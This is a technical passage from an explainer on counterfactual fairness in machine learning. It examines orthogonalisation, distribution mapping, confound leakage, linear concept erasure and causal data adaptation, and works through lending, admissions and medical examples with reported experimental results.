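Zhang and colleagues argue that a single hidden cause can sometimes represent several. For example, room temperature, illness and stress all affect a student's exam score, and the student's comfort during the exam might summarise all three. The mapping works only if this summary combines the factors in the same way for every group.

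### When group membership and features share causes

The proofs also require U to be independent of S. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) point out in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* that randomisation achieves this in a clinical trial. Without randomisation, members of different groups may differ for reasons that group membership did not cause.

Suppose that group 1 in the toy bank earns more only because its members happen to be older, and that group membership has no effect on anyone's income. A person who earns 40 would then have earned 40 in either group, so any decision based on raw income is counterfactually fair. The mapping would make such a decision unfair, because it turns an income of 40 into 60 in group 0 and 30 in group 1.

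Plečko and Bareinboim found evidence of such differences in two standard datasets. Race is associated with age and sex in the COMPAS data on defendants, and sex is associated with age and race in the Adult census data. Race does not cause a person's age, so at least some of these associations must have other sources, such as who ends up in the dataset.

Fawkes and colleagues focus on how people are selected into the data. Sex at birth is close to random across a whole country, but law school applicants are not a random sample of the country. If U were independent of S among applicants, then the men who applied, had they been born female, would all have gone to college, taken the admissions test and achieved the same spread of grades as the women who applied. But in the 1950s, many of them would not have gone to college.

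Their other example is a severe disability that halves the time a person can study. Someone who does well enough to apply despite the disability is probably exceptional, but a method that compares applicants would treat her as average if she were average among disabled applicants. Silva disagrees, noting that a counterfactually fair predictor can still predict at least as high an outcome for a disabled applicant as for a non-disabled applicant with the same score.

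Both points can be true. Suppose a disability lowers a person's score by 20 points, and only people who score at least 60 apply. Without the disability, people in both groups would score 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100. The disabled applicants then have scores of 60, 70 and 80, which average 70, while the other applicants average 80. Orthogonalisation uses this 10-point gap to estimate that a disabled applicant with a 60 would have scored 70 without the disability. That puts her ahead of a non-disabled applicant with a 60, as Silva expects, but without the disability she would have scored 80.

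### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that the causal definition adds little to the simpler requirement of equal approval rates. They support this with a theorem in each direction between the two definitions.

One theorem states that counterfactually fair predictions satisfy demographic parity. In the model of Chen and colleagues, hidden causes have the same distribution in every group, so if changing a person's group would not change their chance of approval, average approval rates must be equal across groups. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves a similar result for university admissions, assuming that sex and choice of department share no hidden causes with each other or with the admission decision. Under that assumption, unequal admission rates rule out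 counterfactual fairness.

The result does not hold when S and the features share causes. If age explains the whole income gap in the toy bank example, approving every applicant with an income above 40 is counterfactually fair, but the bank then approves no one in group 0 and two-thirds of group 1.

In their other, more controversial theorem, Rosenblatt and Witter prove that any predictor with equal approval rates can be turned into a counterfactually fair one. They treat the original prediction as the hidden cause, U. This prediction has the same distribution in every group, so U is independent of S, as required, and the final prediction copies U.

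Silva objects that calling a number a hidden cause does not make it one. Suppose the toy bank approves only the top earner in group 0 and the bottom earner in group 1, so that both groups have an approval rate of one in three. If people would keep their rank, the top earner in group 0 would have been refused in group 1, so the rule is unfair to her. It is fair only if ranks would reverse. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that a predictor with equal approval rates can fail counterfactual fairness once the causal model is specified. Their theorem covers the case where one is free to choose the model afterwards, so the "basically" in their title is an important qualification.

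Silva also explains why the two definitions can seem to coincide. Suppose A = S + U, so that the strong condition holds, and S and U both follow bell curves. The only linear predictors independent of S are those based on A − S, which is U. Requiring independence therefore gives the same predictor as orthogonalisation, and that predictor is counterfactually fair. But this follows from the assumption that U adds the same amount in every group, which the data cannot confirm.

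The disagreement extends to experiments. Rosenblatt and Witter tested two simple methods that standardise or rank-match predicted outcomes within groups, and reported that both were fairer, more accurate and faster than three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness. Silva points out that one of the three was just a model trained without S, which the original paper never recommended. He adds that poor results from a wrong causal model are not evidence against the definition of counterfactual fairness.

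Marginal distribution mapping of a single continuous feature gives groups equal approval rates under any causal model, but whether each applicant would have had the same prediction in another group depends on the causal model.

### Testing past decisions

Chen and colleagues' second theorem uses the processed features to test whether the original decisions, Y, are counterfactually fair. Under the strong condition, they are fair in this sense if and only if Y is independent of S among people with the same orthogonalised features. Under the weak condition, the same holds for mapped features, provided that no continuous feature has gaps in its range in any group.

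People with the same processed features have the same U for the purposes of the decision, so if their approval rates still differ by group, a change of group would have changed someone's chance of approval. The requirement about gaps ensures that people in the same group with different original values get different processed values. Without this requirement, the comparison could mix people whom the lender had reason to treat differently.

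In the toy bank, suppose that officers approved every applicant with an income of 40 or more. Two applicants have a mapped income of 45. The officers refused the one from group 0, who earned 30, and approved the one from group 1, who earned 60. These decisions fail the test even though the officers ignored S. To pass, they would have had to make the same decision for applicants with the same rank within their groups, which requires knowing each applicant's group. The test can also detect unfairness that comparing approval rates would miss. For example, approving only the top earner in group 0 and the bottom earner in group 1 gives equal approval rates but fails the test.

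Chen and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of the test for each combination of settings, using a method that can detect any form of dependence. When the decisions were fair, the test wrongly rejected fairness about 5 per cent of the time, the intended rate. It detected unfair decisions more often as the unfairness or the sample size increased.

Those error rates are little guide to what happens when the causal assumptions are wrong. In the log-normal model, decisions that depend on income are fair only if race affects neither income nor the decision directly. When decisions are fair, the mapping therefore has nothing to correct, so it cannot cause false alarms by assigning people the wrong counterfactual incomes.

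They also tested 203,656 decisions by a financial technology company that lends to young salaried workers in part on the basis of smartphone data, such as the number of calls and contacts. They divided applicants by sex and by whether they were younger than 28, mapped the features, and fitted a logistic regression for approval. The regression gives these approval probabilities for an applicant with average values on the other attributes:

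| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 92.4% | 94.8% |
| Men | 89.9% | 94.6% |

The p-value was almost zero, so the test rejected fairness. But with so many applicants, even a tiny difference would be statistically significant. The size of the gaps is more informative. Younger and older men differed by almost 5 points, but older men and older women differed by only 0.2. Some of this could reflect information that the lender had and the researchers did not, or a logistic regression that fits the data poorly. The result also depends on the assumption that a 25-year-old man would keep his rank on salary and phone use if he were older or a woman.

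### Repeated decisions

Some systems make repeated decisions about the same person. In the PowerED study, software chose a weekly treatment for each of 207 patients at risk of harm from opioid painkillers. The options were a short automated call, a longer recorded call or a 20-minute conversation with a counsellor. The software used reinforcement learning, a method for learning from past decisions and their results which actions lead to good outcomes over time.

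Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, extend orthogonalisation to this setting. Processing each week separately is not enough, because group membership affects this week's pain both directly and through earlier weeks. Their method therefore works forward from the first week. Let xₜ be a patient's pain in week t, dₜ her treatment, and m(x, d, s) the average pain in the following week for people in group s with pain x and treatment d. The estimate of what her pain would have been in group r is

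x̂ₜ(r) = m(x̂ₜ₋₁(r), dₜ₋₁, r) + xₜ − m(xₜ₋₁, dₜ₋₁, s).

The last two terms are the amount by which her actual pain differed from the prediction for her own group. The method adds this difference to the prediction for the other group.

Suppose that, for a given treatment, next week's pain score averages 2 points more than half of this week's score in group 0, and 3 points more than half in group 1. A patient in group 0 has a pain score of 4 this week and would have had 6 in group 1. Her predicted score for next week is 4, but she reports 5. In group 1, her predicted score would have been 6, so the method adds the same one-point difference and estimates 7. The software bases its decision on the pair (5, 7). If she had belonged to group 1 and reported 7, the software would have received the same pair.

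The method also processes the rewards, which measure how well each treatment worked, by averaging a patient's estimated rewards across groups. This step helps the software find good treatments but is not necessary for fairness.

This approach assumes that the hidden cause adds the same amount in every group, which is the strong condition applied to every week. It also uses a definition of fairness that treats past treatments as fixed. If the software unfairly denied a patient counselling in March, her April treatment can still count as fair even if it doesn't make up for that. Wang and colleagues describe a stricter definition that would correct for past decisions, but it would give the software less information and so lead to worse outcomes.

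They measured unfairness as the share of decisions that would change if a patient's group changed. In the PowerED data, deleting S gave unfairness of between 0.08 and 0.21, depending on whether S was education, age, sex or ethnicity. Their method gave lower values for all four, between 0.06 and 0.16. A software library for the method, described in *PyCFRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), includes an artificial example with a much larger difference. Unfairness was 0.407 with S included, 0.446 with S deleted and 0.042 with the method. The expected total reward fell from 8.6 to 7.4, compared with −1.4 for random decisions.

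Zhang and colleagues replace the additive step with marginal distribution mapping. Each week, they estimate the patient's rank among people with the same group, previous pain and previous treatment. They then find the value at the same rank in the other group, given the pain she would have had in that group the week before. In the example above, suppose that scores follow bell curves around their predictions, with a standard deviation of 1 in group 0 and 2 in group 1. The patient is one standard deviation above her prediction, so her estimated score in group 1 becomes 8 instead of 7.

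This requires only that each score and reward rise strictly with a single hidden cause in every group, a stricter wording of the weak condition. In simulations where the hidden cause did not simply add a constant, the new method was fairer than all the others except random choice, and it became fairer with more data. The PowerED results were less consistent:

| Sensitive attribute | S deleted | Mapping each week separately | 2025 method | 2026 method |
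|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Ethnicity | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Sex | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Age | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Mapping each week separately was never better than deleting S, which supports the case for processing the weeks in sequence. For sex, however, deletion was fairer than either sequential method. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sex may have had little effect on pain scores, so the errors in estimating counterfactual scores outweighed the benefit of the correction.

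The comparison also favours the 2026 method, because the researchers measured unfairness using that method's own estimates of the counterfactual scores. The data are poorly suited to measuring how much fairness reduces rewards, because average expected rewards ranged only from 56.9 for random decisions to 57.5 for the best policy, a difference about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

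## Recovering group membership from the processed features

A transformation that treats everyone alike cannot add information about S to the data. If it turns every income of 40 into 45, anyone who can guess a person's group from the 45 could have guessed it from the 40. But orthogonalisation and marginal distribution mapping change each value by an amount that depends on the person's group. If that change is detectable in the processed features, S can be easier to predict from them than from the raw ones.

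### Decimals that identify the group

Suppose a lender records years of schooling in whole numbers. The average is 12 in group 0 and 13.5 in an equally large group 1, so the overall average is 12.75. Orthogonalisation adds 0.75 to every value in group 0 and subtracts 0.75 from every value in group 1.

| Years of schooling | Processed value in group 0 | Processed value in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11.75 | 10.25 |
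| 12 | 12.75 | 11.25 |
| 13 | 13.75 | 12.25 |

Before processing, an applicant with 12 years of schooling could belong to either group. After processing, every value in group 0 ends in .75 and every value in group 1 ends in .25, so the decimals identify everyone's group. The correlation with S is still zero, and a linear score cannot use the pattern. A decision tree can use it, but needs many splits because the two groups' values alternate (such as 11.25, 11.75, 12.25, 12.75). For a yes-or-no feature, which takes only four values after processing, three splits are enough.

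Weaker removal does not solve the problem. At a strength of 0.01, 12 years of schooling becomes 12.0075 in group 0 and 11.9925 in group 1. This change is too small to matter for any other purpose, but it still reveals everyone's group. The two groups' decimals match only if the removal strength multiplied by the gap between the group averages is a whole number. Here that happens at a strength of two-thirds, when all values end in .5.

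Continuous attributes leak in the same way. If schooling falls by 0.02 years for each year of age and the average applicant is 40, a 50-year-old with 12 years of schooling gets a processed value of 12.20 and a 51-year-old gets 12.22. The decimals then reveal each applicant's age.

Rounding the processed values to whole years would hide the decimals but also undo part of the correction. Group 0 would gain a full year and group 1 would lose one, leaving averages of 13 and 12.5. Rounding at random, so that 12.75 becomes 13 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, keeps the expected averages equal but adds noise.

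### Ties in marginal distribution mapping

Marginal distribution mapping has a similar problem when many people share a value, as in the earlier example of home ownership. Suppose 30 per cent of group 0 and 60 per cent of an equally large group 1 have a savings account. People without one have a rank of 0.7 in group 0 and 0.4 in group 1. At rank 0.7 the value is 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1, so "no" becomes 0.5 for group 0. At rank 0.4 the value is 0 in both groups, so "no" stays 0 for group 1. "Yes" stays 1 in both groups.

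The best guess of S from the raw feature assigns account holders to group 1 and everyone else to group 0. This is wrong for 30 per cent of group 0 and 40 per cent of group 1, a balanced error rate of 0.35. After the mapping, only account holders' group membership is ambiguous, and the balanced error rate falls to 0.15. The largest possible gap in approval rates between the groups therefore rises from 30 to 70 percentage points. But the gap between the groups' average feature values shrinks from 0.30 to 0.05, so an auditor who looked only at averages would think the mapping had worked.

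Chen and colleagues say that redefining the hidden cause U as a person's within-group rank also works for discrete features, but this fails in the savings example. Suppose U runs from 0 to 1, and people have an account if U is above 0.7 in group 0 or above 0.4 in group 1. Someone with U = 0.2 would have no account in either group, but their processed value would be 0.5 in group 0 and 0 in group 1. Someone with U = 0.5 would get 0.5 in group 0 and 1 in group 1. Only people with U above 0.7 get the same value in both groups. The proof requires each person's computed rank to equal their U, but the formula gives everyone in a tie the highest of the tied ranks.

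Johndrow and Lum's remedy, which gives tied people random ranks, also works with this formula. People without an account draw a rank between 0 and 0.7 in group 0, and between 0 and 0.4 in group 1. Account holders draw from the remaining ranks in their group. Both groups then have the same distribution:

| Rank drawn | Processed value | Share of each group | Who they are in group 0 | Who they are in group 1 |
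|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.4 | 0 | 40% | People without an account | People without an account |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.5 | 30% | People without an account | Account holders |
| Above 0.7 | 1 | 30% | Account holders | Account holders |

Random ranks make each feature's distribution the same in both groups, but they do not guarantee counterfactual fairness. An applicant in group 0 without an account can receive only 0 or 0.5. In group 1, she might have had an account and drawn a rank that gave her a 1. Random ranks also do not remove information about group membership from combinations of features, such as the two features that match in one group and differ in the other.

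### Recovery by tabular foundation models

Kenfack and colleagues studied three tabular foundation models, TabPFN, TabICL and TabDPT. These are neural networks trained in advance on many tables. Given labelled rows as context, they predict the labels of new rows without further training. The researchers processed the features with Fairlearn's CorrelationRemover, which performs orthogonalisation, at full strength. They then used TabPFN and TabICL to predict S from the processed features.

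The experiments used eight datasets. Five came from the 2018 American Community Survey (ACS) for Alabama, and another, CelebA, consists of descriptions of celebrity faces. The table shows how accurately TabPFN recovered the sensitive attribute S, and the gap between the groups' rates of favourable predictions when the model predicted the outcome Y.

| Dataset | S | Recovery from raw features (%) | Recovery after processing (%) | Gap with raw features (points) | Gap after processing (points) |
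|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS income | Sex | 77.2 | 100.0 | 14.2 | 26.8 |
| ACS employment | Sex | 64.0 | 100.0 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| ACS mobility | Sex | 68.3 | 100.0 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| German credit | Age | 72.5 | 100.0 | 5.1 | 11.8 |
| ACS travel time | Sex | 75.9 | 100.0 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| ACS public insurance | Sex | 91.4 | 100.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Diabetes | Race | 80.2 | 100.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| CelebA | Sex | 84.7 | 100.0 | 14.5 | 13.2 |

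TabICL recovered S almost as well, with an accuracy of at least 99.9 per cent on every dataset. The income gap nearly doubled, from 14 to 27 percentage points. The paper's text gives the rise as 0.14 to 0.26 per cent, but the units are wrong, since the appendix lists the values as 14.21 and 26.81 after multiplying by 100.

Kenfack and colleagues suggest that foundation models can uncover the pattern of the transformation because they were trained on such varied tables. But the pattern may be easy to find. The CelebA features are yes-or-no attributes, and surveys usually record things like age in whole numbers, so the decimals introduced by the transformation can identify the group. CorrelationRemover also shifts new rows by exactly the amounts it learned from the training data, so a model that has learned the decimals from the context rows can use them to identify the group in new rows.

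Perfect recovery made predictions substantially less fair on four datasets, as measured by the gap in true positive rates, but had little effect on the others. A model with access to S benefits from using it only if S helps to predict Y once the other features are known. On the income data, accuracy rose slightly after processing, from 80.8 to 81.4 per cent, while the gap jumped from 5.5 to 27.4 points, which suggests that the model was using S. The German credit result is less certain because the dataset has only 990 people and the gap varied widely between runs.

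#### Processing only the training data

Kenfack and colleagues recommend processing the context rows but leaving new rows unchanged. On the income data, this made predictions fairer than using raw features throughout, and TabPFN's accuracy in recovering S fell to 53.8 per cent.

That figure does not show that the information about S is gone, because the new rows are still raw, and the same model recovers S from them with 77.2 per cent accuracy when its context rows are also raw. Processed context rows may lead the model to rely on decimals that the new rows do not have. In some cases it seems to have put almost everyone in the same group. On the public insurance data, its accuracy was 57.8 per cent but its F1 score was 0.1 out of 100, so it correctly identified almost nobody in one of the two groups.

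Processing only the training data can still make predictions fairer, and a lender then does not need to know S for new applicants. In the earlier example of credit limits, a regression trained on orthogonalised incomes had a coefficient of 0.5. It gives average limits of 20 in group 0 and 35 in group 1 when applied to raw incomes, a gap of 15. The gap was 20.7 when S was deleted and the regression was trained on raw incomes, and there was no gap when both the training data and the new applicants' data were processed. Processing only the training data therefore keeps the regression from using income as a proxy for S, but it does not remove the effect of the income difference between the groups.

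The same caution applies to Kenfack and colleagues' preferred method, which leaves all features unchanged and uses as context only people for whom a separate classifier cannot confidently predict S. On the income data, this reduced the gap in favourable predictions to 8.9 points and accuracy to 80.1 per cent. TabPFN's recovery of S fell to 51.3 per cent, but the new rows again contained all their original proxies for S.

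### Confound leakage

This kind of leakage also occurs in models other than foundation models. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, August 2026) tested CorrelationRemover with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. On the Alabama income data with sex as S, XGBoost's predictions were much less fair after processing than with raw features. CorrelationRemover worked best with logistic regression, as expected, since it removes only linear relationships.

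Medical researchers use orthogonalisation, which they call confound regression, to stop a model from relying on characteristics such as age when it should be detecting a disease. *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that the procedure can instead add information about those characteristics to the features.

The main test takes the idea to its extreme and removes the outcome itself from the features, which should make the outcome harder to predict. The same applies to the toy bank whose officers approved everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. S and Y are identical there, so removing one also removes the other.

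Hamdan and colleagues used a decision tree with at most two levels of splits to predict which bank customers would open a term deposit. Removing the outcome from the features raised the AUC from 0.75 to 0.98, even though the processed features typically had a correlation of 0.99 with the original ones. To find out why, the researchers shuffled each feature among the customers before processing, which removed any real information about them. The AUC still rose, from 0.48 before processing to 0.99 afterwards, so the processing itself must have added the information. Even shuffled features have slightly different averages in the two groups by chance. Subtracting each group's average therefore shifts the two groups' values by different amounts, which lets the tree tell them apart.

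Hamdan and colleagues repeated the test on ten standard datasets. Performance improved on eight with decision trees, on seven with both random forests and neural networks, and on five with support vector machines, which can also learn curved boundaries. Linear models performed worse after processing, as expected. Real sensitive attributes rarely match the outcome exactly, so the researchers also simulated confounds whose correlation with the outcome ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, and still found signs of leakage on five of the ten datasets.

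#### Rounding and outliers

Limited precision is one cause. Hamdan and colleagues generated a random feature and an unrelated continuous outcome, then removed the outcome from the feature. When the feature kept all its decimals, a decision tree could not predict the outcome. When they rounded the feature before processing, the tree explained about 70 per cent of the outcome's variation. In another simulation, a yes-or-no feature was equally common in both groups, and the groups could not be told apart after processing. Swapping just two people's values before processing made the groups perfectly distinguishable.

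Outliers and skewed distributions can cause leakage even without rounding. Suppose everyone in group 0 earns between 38 and 42, with an average of 40. In group 1, which is the same size, 90% of people have the same income distribution as group 0 and the other 10% earn 240. The group averages are 40 and 60. Orthogonalisation moves everyone in group 0 to between 48 and 52, and most of group 1 to between 28 and 32. The two groups' incomes no longer overlap, although almost all of them did before processing. Marginal distribution mapping largely avoids this problem when a feature has no ties, because an outlier affects only the values at the highest ranks.

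This second cause can matter in practice. Hamdan and colleagues trained a random forest to detect attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) using 6,016 features from recordings of 126 people's speech. Removing age, sex, education and a depression score from these features raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. Most of the increase appears to be leakage from the depression score, which had a correlation of 0.61 with the diagnosis. When the researchers removed only that score from shuffled features, the AUC was still 0.84. A clinic using this model might diagnose people with ADHD because they were depressed.

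*Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* describes a similar case, in which removing sex, age and education from speech features slightly improved predictions of cognitive test scores. The paper attributes the improvement to leakage, but such a small difference could have other explanations. Removing a confound can also make a real relationship easier to find.

#### Tests for leakage

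Hamdan and colleagues recommend comparing performance with and without processing, and investigating any improvement. Shuffling the features before processing helps show whether the improvement comes from leakage. But this test can miss leakage that depends on how a feature's distribution differs between groups, because shuffling erases those differences. In one simulation, shuffling separately within each group revealed leakage that ordinary shuffling had missed. The researchers know of no procedure that can rule out leakage altogether.

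A lender can also test directly how well different models recover S. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), which analyses people's preferences in tasks such as judging jokes and creative writing, tests whether unwanted features can still be predicted after linear removal. It uses a linear model, a neural network, boosted trees and a nearest-neighbour method, and compares their results with those on shuffled data. Also removing what a nonlinear model could still predict lowered the AUC by at most 0.021 on any task, so the remaining nonlinear information had little effect on the paper's results. A lender would have to repeat such a test on its own data, since the amount of leakage depends on the features and the model.

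### Concept erasure in embeddings

Neural networks often summarise an image or a text as an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that other models can use as features. Hospitals, for example, can share embeddings of X-rays instead of the images. Linear concept erasure is meant to remove an attribute such as sex from the embeddings before anyone else uses them.

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) examine what information about S these methods leave in the embeddings. (This He is not the author of the 2019 orthogonalisation paper.) The usual goal is linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of S from the embeddings does better than a constant guess under any convex measure of error. This holds exactly when every number in the embedding has the same average in each group. Orthogonalisation achieves the same condition for ordinary features.

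A widely used method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), achieves linear guardedness with the smallest total squared change that any linear transformation allows. If E is an embedding, μ the average embedding and Σ the matrix of variances and covariances, the processed embedding is

r(E) = E − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (E − μ).

The factor Σ^(−1/2) rescales the embeddings so they vary equally in all directions. P then picks out the direction in which the groups' averages differ, and Σ^(1/2) restores the original scale. With two groups, LEACE removes one direction.

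Fitting LEACE requires S, but applying it to new people does not, because the formula is the same for everyone. For the same reason, LEACE cannot mark the groups with different decimals. However, it removes all variation in the chosen direction, including differences within groups. In the toy bank, where income is the only feature, LEACE would replace every income with 45.

#### What nonlinear models can recover

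He, Li and colleagues applied LEACE to embeddings of CelebA photographs from four neural networks. They tested 85 pairs of attributes, with one attribute in each pair as S and the other as Y. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear model's AUC for recovering S was exactly 0.5, as the theory guarantees. On new photographs, its AUC averaged between 0.54 and 0.55, depending on the network that produced the embeddings. A small neural network trained to recover S had an average AUC between 0.86 and 0.90 on the same photographs.

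#### What remains among people with the same outcome

Features with equal group averages can also reveal group membership to someone who knows the outcome. Suppose that 20 per cent of group 0 and 80 per cent of group 1 would repay a loan. In both groups, a score averages 1 among people who would repay and 0 among the others, so its average does not depend on S among people with the same outcome. But its overall average is 0.2 in group 0 and 0.8 in group 1, so it correlates with S. Orthogonalisation subtracts these averages, leaving people who would repay with an average score of 0.8 in group 0 and 0.2 in group 1. Anyone who knows who repaid can now use the score to help guess their group.

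He, Li and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable when S and Y are related. If a linear score has the same average in every group but still helps predict Y, its average among people with the same outcome must differ between groups.

They tested the consequences on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task, Y, was to detect a collapsed lung, and S was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. The two are closely related, since 88 per cent of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of those without. The researchers compared LEACE with their own version, task-conditional LEACE, which equalises averages only among patients with the same diagnosis. These are the AUCs for embeddings from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays:

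| What the model predicts | Raw embeddings | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, without knowing the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Collapsed lung, using a linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, using a neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the embeddings still contain information about the chest tube beyond the diagnosis. Among patients with the same diagnosis, they predict the tube with an AUC of 0.771, well above chance. An auditor might miss this by looking only at the overall AUC of 0.804, which is lower than the 0.886 achieved using the diagnosis alone. Task-conditional LEACE leaves about as much of this information but makes it much easier for a linear model to detect a collapsed lung. Neither method offers strong protection against nonlinear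 models. The estimates are somewhat uncertain because each test set has only 34 patients with a tube but no collapsed lung.

In an additional analysis, orthogonalisation did worse than no processing. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a neural network's AUC for detecting the chest tube was 0.07 to 0.14 higher with orthogonalised embeddings than with raw ones, depending on which network had produced the embeddings. He, Li and colleagues attribute this to subtracting group averages that differ partly because of the diagnosis, as in the loan example.

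*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) also finds that low linear leakage overall does not guarantee low leakage within each outcome. On Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies, most of the erasure methods it tested met the overall limit but left S easy to recover once the outcome was known.

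## Which group differences should be removed, and may group membership be used to do it

Even if a method removed every trace of S, someone would still have to decide whether removing it was right. Some group differences in the features are both legitimate and relevant to the decision, and full removal erases them along with the rest.

### A test score and a blood test

A university admits students by a test. Two equally large groups are equally able, but group 1 went to better schools, which added 10 points to the score of each student in that group. The scores are 60, 70 and 80 in group 0 and 70, 80 and 90 in group 1. Because the groups differ only by a constant, orthogonalisation and marginal distribution mapping both produce 65, 75 and 85 for each group. Equally able students now have equal scores, so a university that wants to select for ability has a better measure.

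But Y might be whether a student passes the first year, and poor schooling may have left some students less prepared for it. If everyone with a raw score of 75 or more passes, and everyone else fails, the raw score predicts the outcome perfectly. After processing, a student from group 0 who scored 70 and a student from group 1 who scored 80 both have a 75, although only the second would pass, so the processing makes the predictions worse. The university may still have good reasons to admit both students, especially if it can offer the teaching that the first one missed. That would be a decision about who should bear the consequences of bad schools.

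Removing group differences is harder to defend in medicine. For example, a disease might affect 20 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, and a blood marker might average 50 in healthy people and 80 in ill people of either sex. The marker would then average 56 in women and 62 in men, but only because more men are ill. With equal numbers of women and men, orthogonalisation would add 3 to every woman's reading and subtract 3 from every man's. A reading of 80 would become 83 for a woman and 77 for a man, even though ill people of both sexes average 80.

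Marginal distribution mapping can do more damage. If 20 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men are ill, and every ill person has a higher reading than every healthy person, then the women between the 60th and 80th percentiles for their sex are healthy and the men between those percentiles for theirs are ill. The mapping gives these women and men the same readings, so a clinic that treats everyone above some processed reading must miss ill men, treat healthy women, or both.

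| Share of each sex treated | Ill men missed, per 100 men | Healthy women treated, per 100 women |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 0 |
| 30% | 10 | 10 |
| 40% | 0 | 20 |

### Equal rates against equal errors

With the raw marker, the clinic could treat exactly the people who are ill, which satisfies equalised odds. But it would treat 20 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, so even this perfect predictor falls short of demographic parity by 20 percentage points.

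Imperfect predictors face the same conflict. The share of a group that a classifier selects is

false positive rate + (true positive rate − false positive rate) × outcome rate.

Under equalised odds, only the outcome rate differs between groups. With a true positive rate of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 10 per cent, the clinic treats 24 per cent of women and 38 per cent of men. The gap closes only if the true and false positive rates are equal, in which case the clinic treats ill people no more often than healthy ones.

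Demographic parity also sets a minimum error rate. If the clinic treats a share q of each sex, it makes the wrong decision for at least |q − 0.2| of women and |q − 0.4| of men. These two error rates add up to at least 0.2, so with equal numbers of women and men, at least 10 per cent of all patients get the wrong decision, however good the data are. Every row of the table reaches this minimum.

All of this assumes that the recorded outcomes are accurate. If 40 per cent of women also had the disease but doctors diagnosed only half of them, the records would look the same, and a classifier that matched them perfectly would leave half of the ill women untreated. Johndrow and Lum preferred demographic parity because they similarly distrusted re-arrest as a measure of reoffending. The choice between the two measures therefore depends partly on how much one trusts Y.

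### Keeping legitimate differences

A lower removal strength limits the damage, but it shrinks legitimate and illegitimate differences by the same proportion. At a strength of one half, the schooling gap falls from 10 points to 5 and the marker gap from 6 to 3, whether or not either should be removed.

It is more selective to decide which features may differ between groups and process only the rest. Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, call a feature "resolving" if S affects it in a way that people consider non-discriminatory. Their method, fairadapt, needs a causal graph (a diagram of which attributes affect which others) and a baseline group. It works from causes to effects:

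1. Find a person's rank on an attribute among people in the same group who have the same values on its direct causes.
2. Look up the value at that rank in the baseline group, among people whose causes have this person's processed values.
3. Leave resolving features as they are.

This resembles Johndrow and Lum's chained repair, but it keeps the features related to one another. If education raises salaries in the baseline group, it still does so in the processed data.

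The choice of resolving features can greatly affect how much of a group difference remains. In *fairadapt*, Plečko, Bennett and Meinshausen (2024) use artificial data on university applicants in which sex affects school achievement, an admission test and the final score. Processing all three variables cuts the gap between the sexes' average final scores from 0.70 to almost zero. If the test is treated as resolving, the gap falls only to 0.30.

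The data can't determine which group differences should be removed. At Berkeley in the 1970s, women tended to apply to departments with lower admission rates, and someone who regards the choice of department as free might keep that difference. A difference can also be acceptable for one decision but not for another. Plečko and Meinshausen suggest that an employer might keep differences in physical strength when hiring for a physical job, while an athletics programme might not want them to give men an advantage. Plečko and colleagues leave the choice to social scientists who know the context.

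The choice also determines which measure of fairness the predictions can satisfy. With no resolving features, fairadapt aims at demographic parity. If every feature is resolving, an accurate model can satisfy calibration, which means that people with the same predicted probability have the same outcome rate in every group. Equalised odds follow if one accepts the outcome as fair and S affects the features only through the outcome. The blood marker is such a feature, since sex affects it only through the disease.

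Some features are partly legitimate. A defendant's number of earlier convictions reflects both their behaviour and how heavily the police patrol their neighbourhood. Plečko and Meinshausen therefore outline an extension that removes only the effect of group membership that occurs through policing. It requires data on policing, which court records may not include.

Even without resolving features, the results for individuals can be surprising. In the COMPAS data, with white defendants as the baseline, a 30-year-old non-white man with 17 prior offences and no juvenile record had 13 prior offences after processing. Another man of the same age went from 20 prior offences and two juvenile felonies to 11 and none. Processing therefore reversed which man had the worse record, presumably because the method ranks prior offences among people with similar juvenile records. Plečko and Meinshausen note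 that the choice of baseline also matters, since a model predicts less reoffending when white defendants are the baseline than when Black defendants are.

### When a kept feature becomes a proxy

If only some features are processed, the others can bring back the difference that the processing removed. Suppose the toy bank sets every credit limit at half of income, so limits average 15 in group 0 and 30 in group 1. Everyone in group 0 works 30 hours a week and everyone in group 1 works 40. The bank orthogonalises income but keeps hours, which it regards as a legitimate difference.

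Hours had no influence on the limits. But a regression on processed income and hours gives hours a coefficient of 1.5, because hours are now the only feature that can explain the gap of 15 between the groups' average limits, and its predictions reproduce the whole gap.

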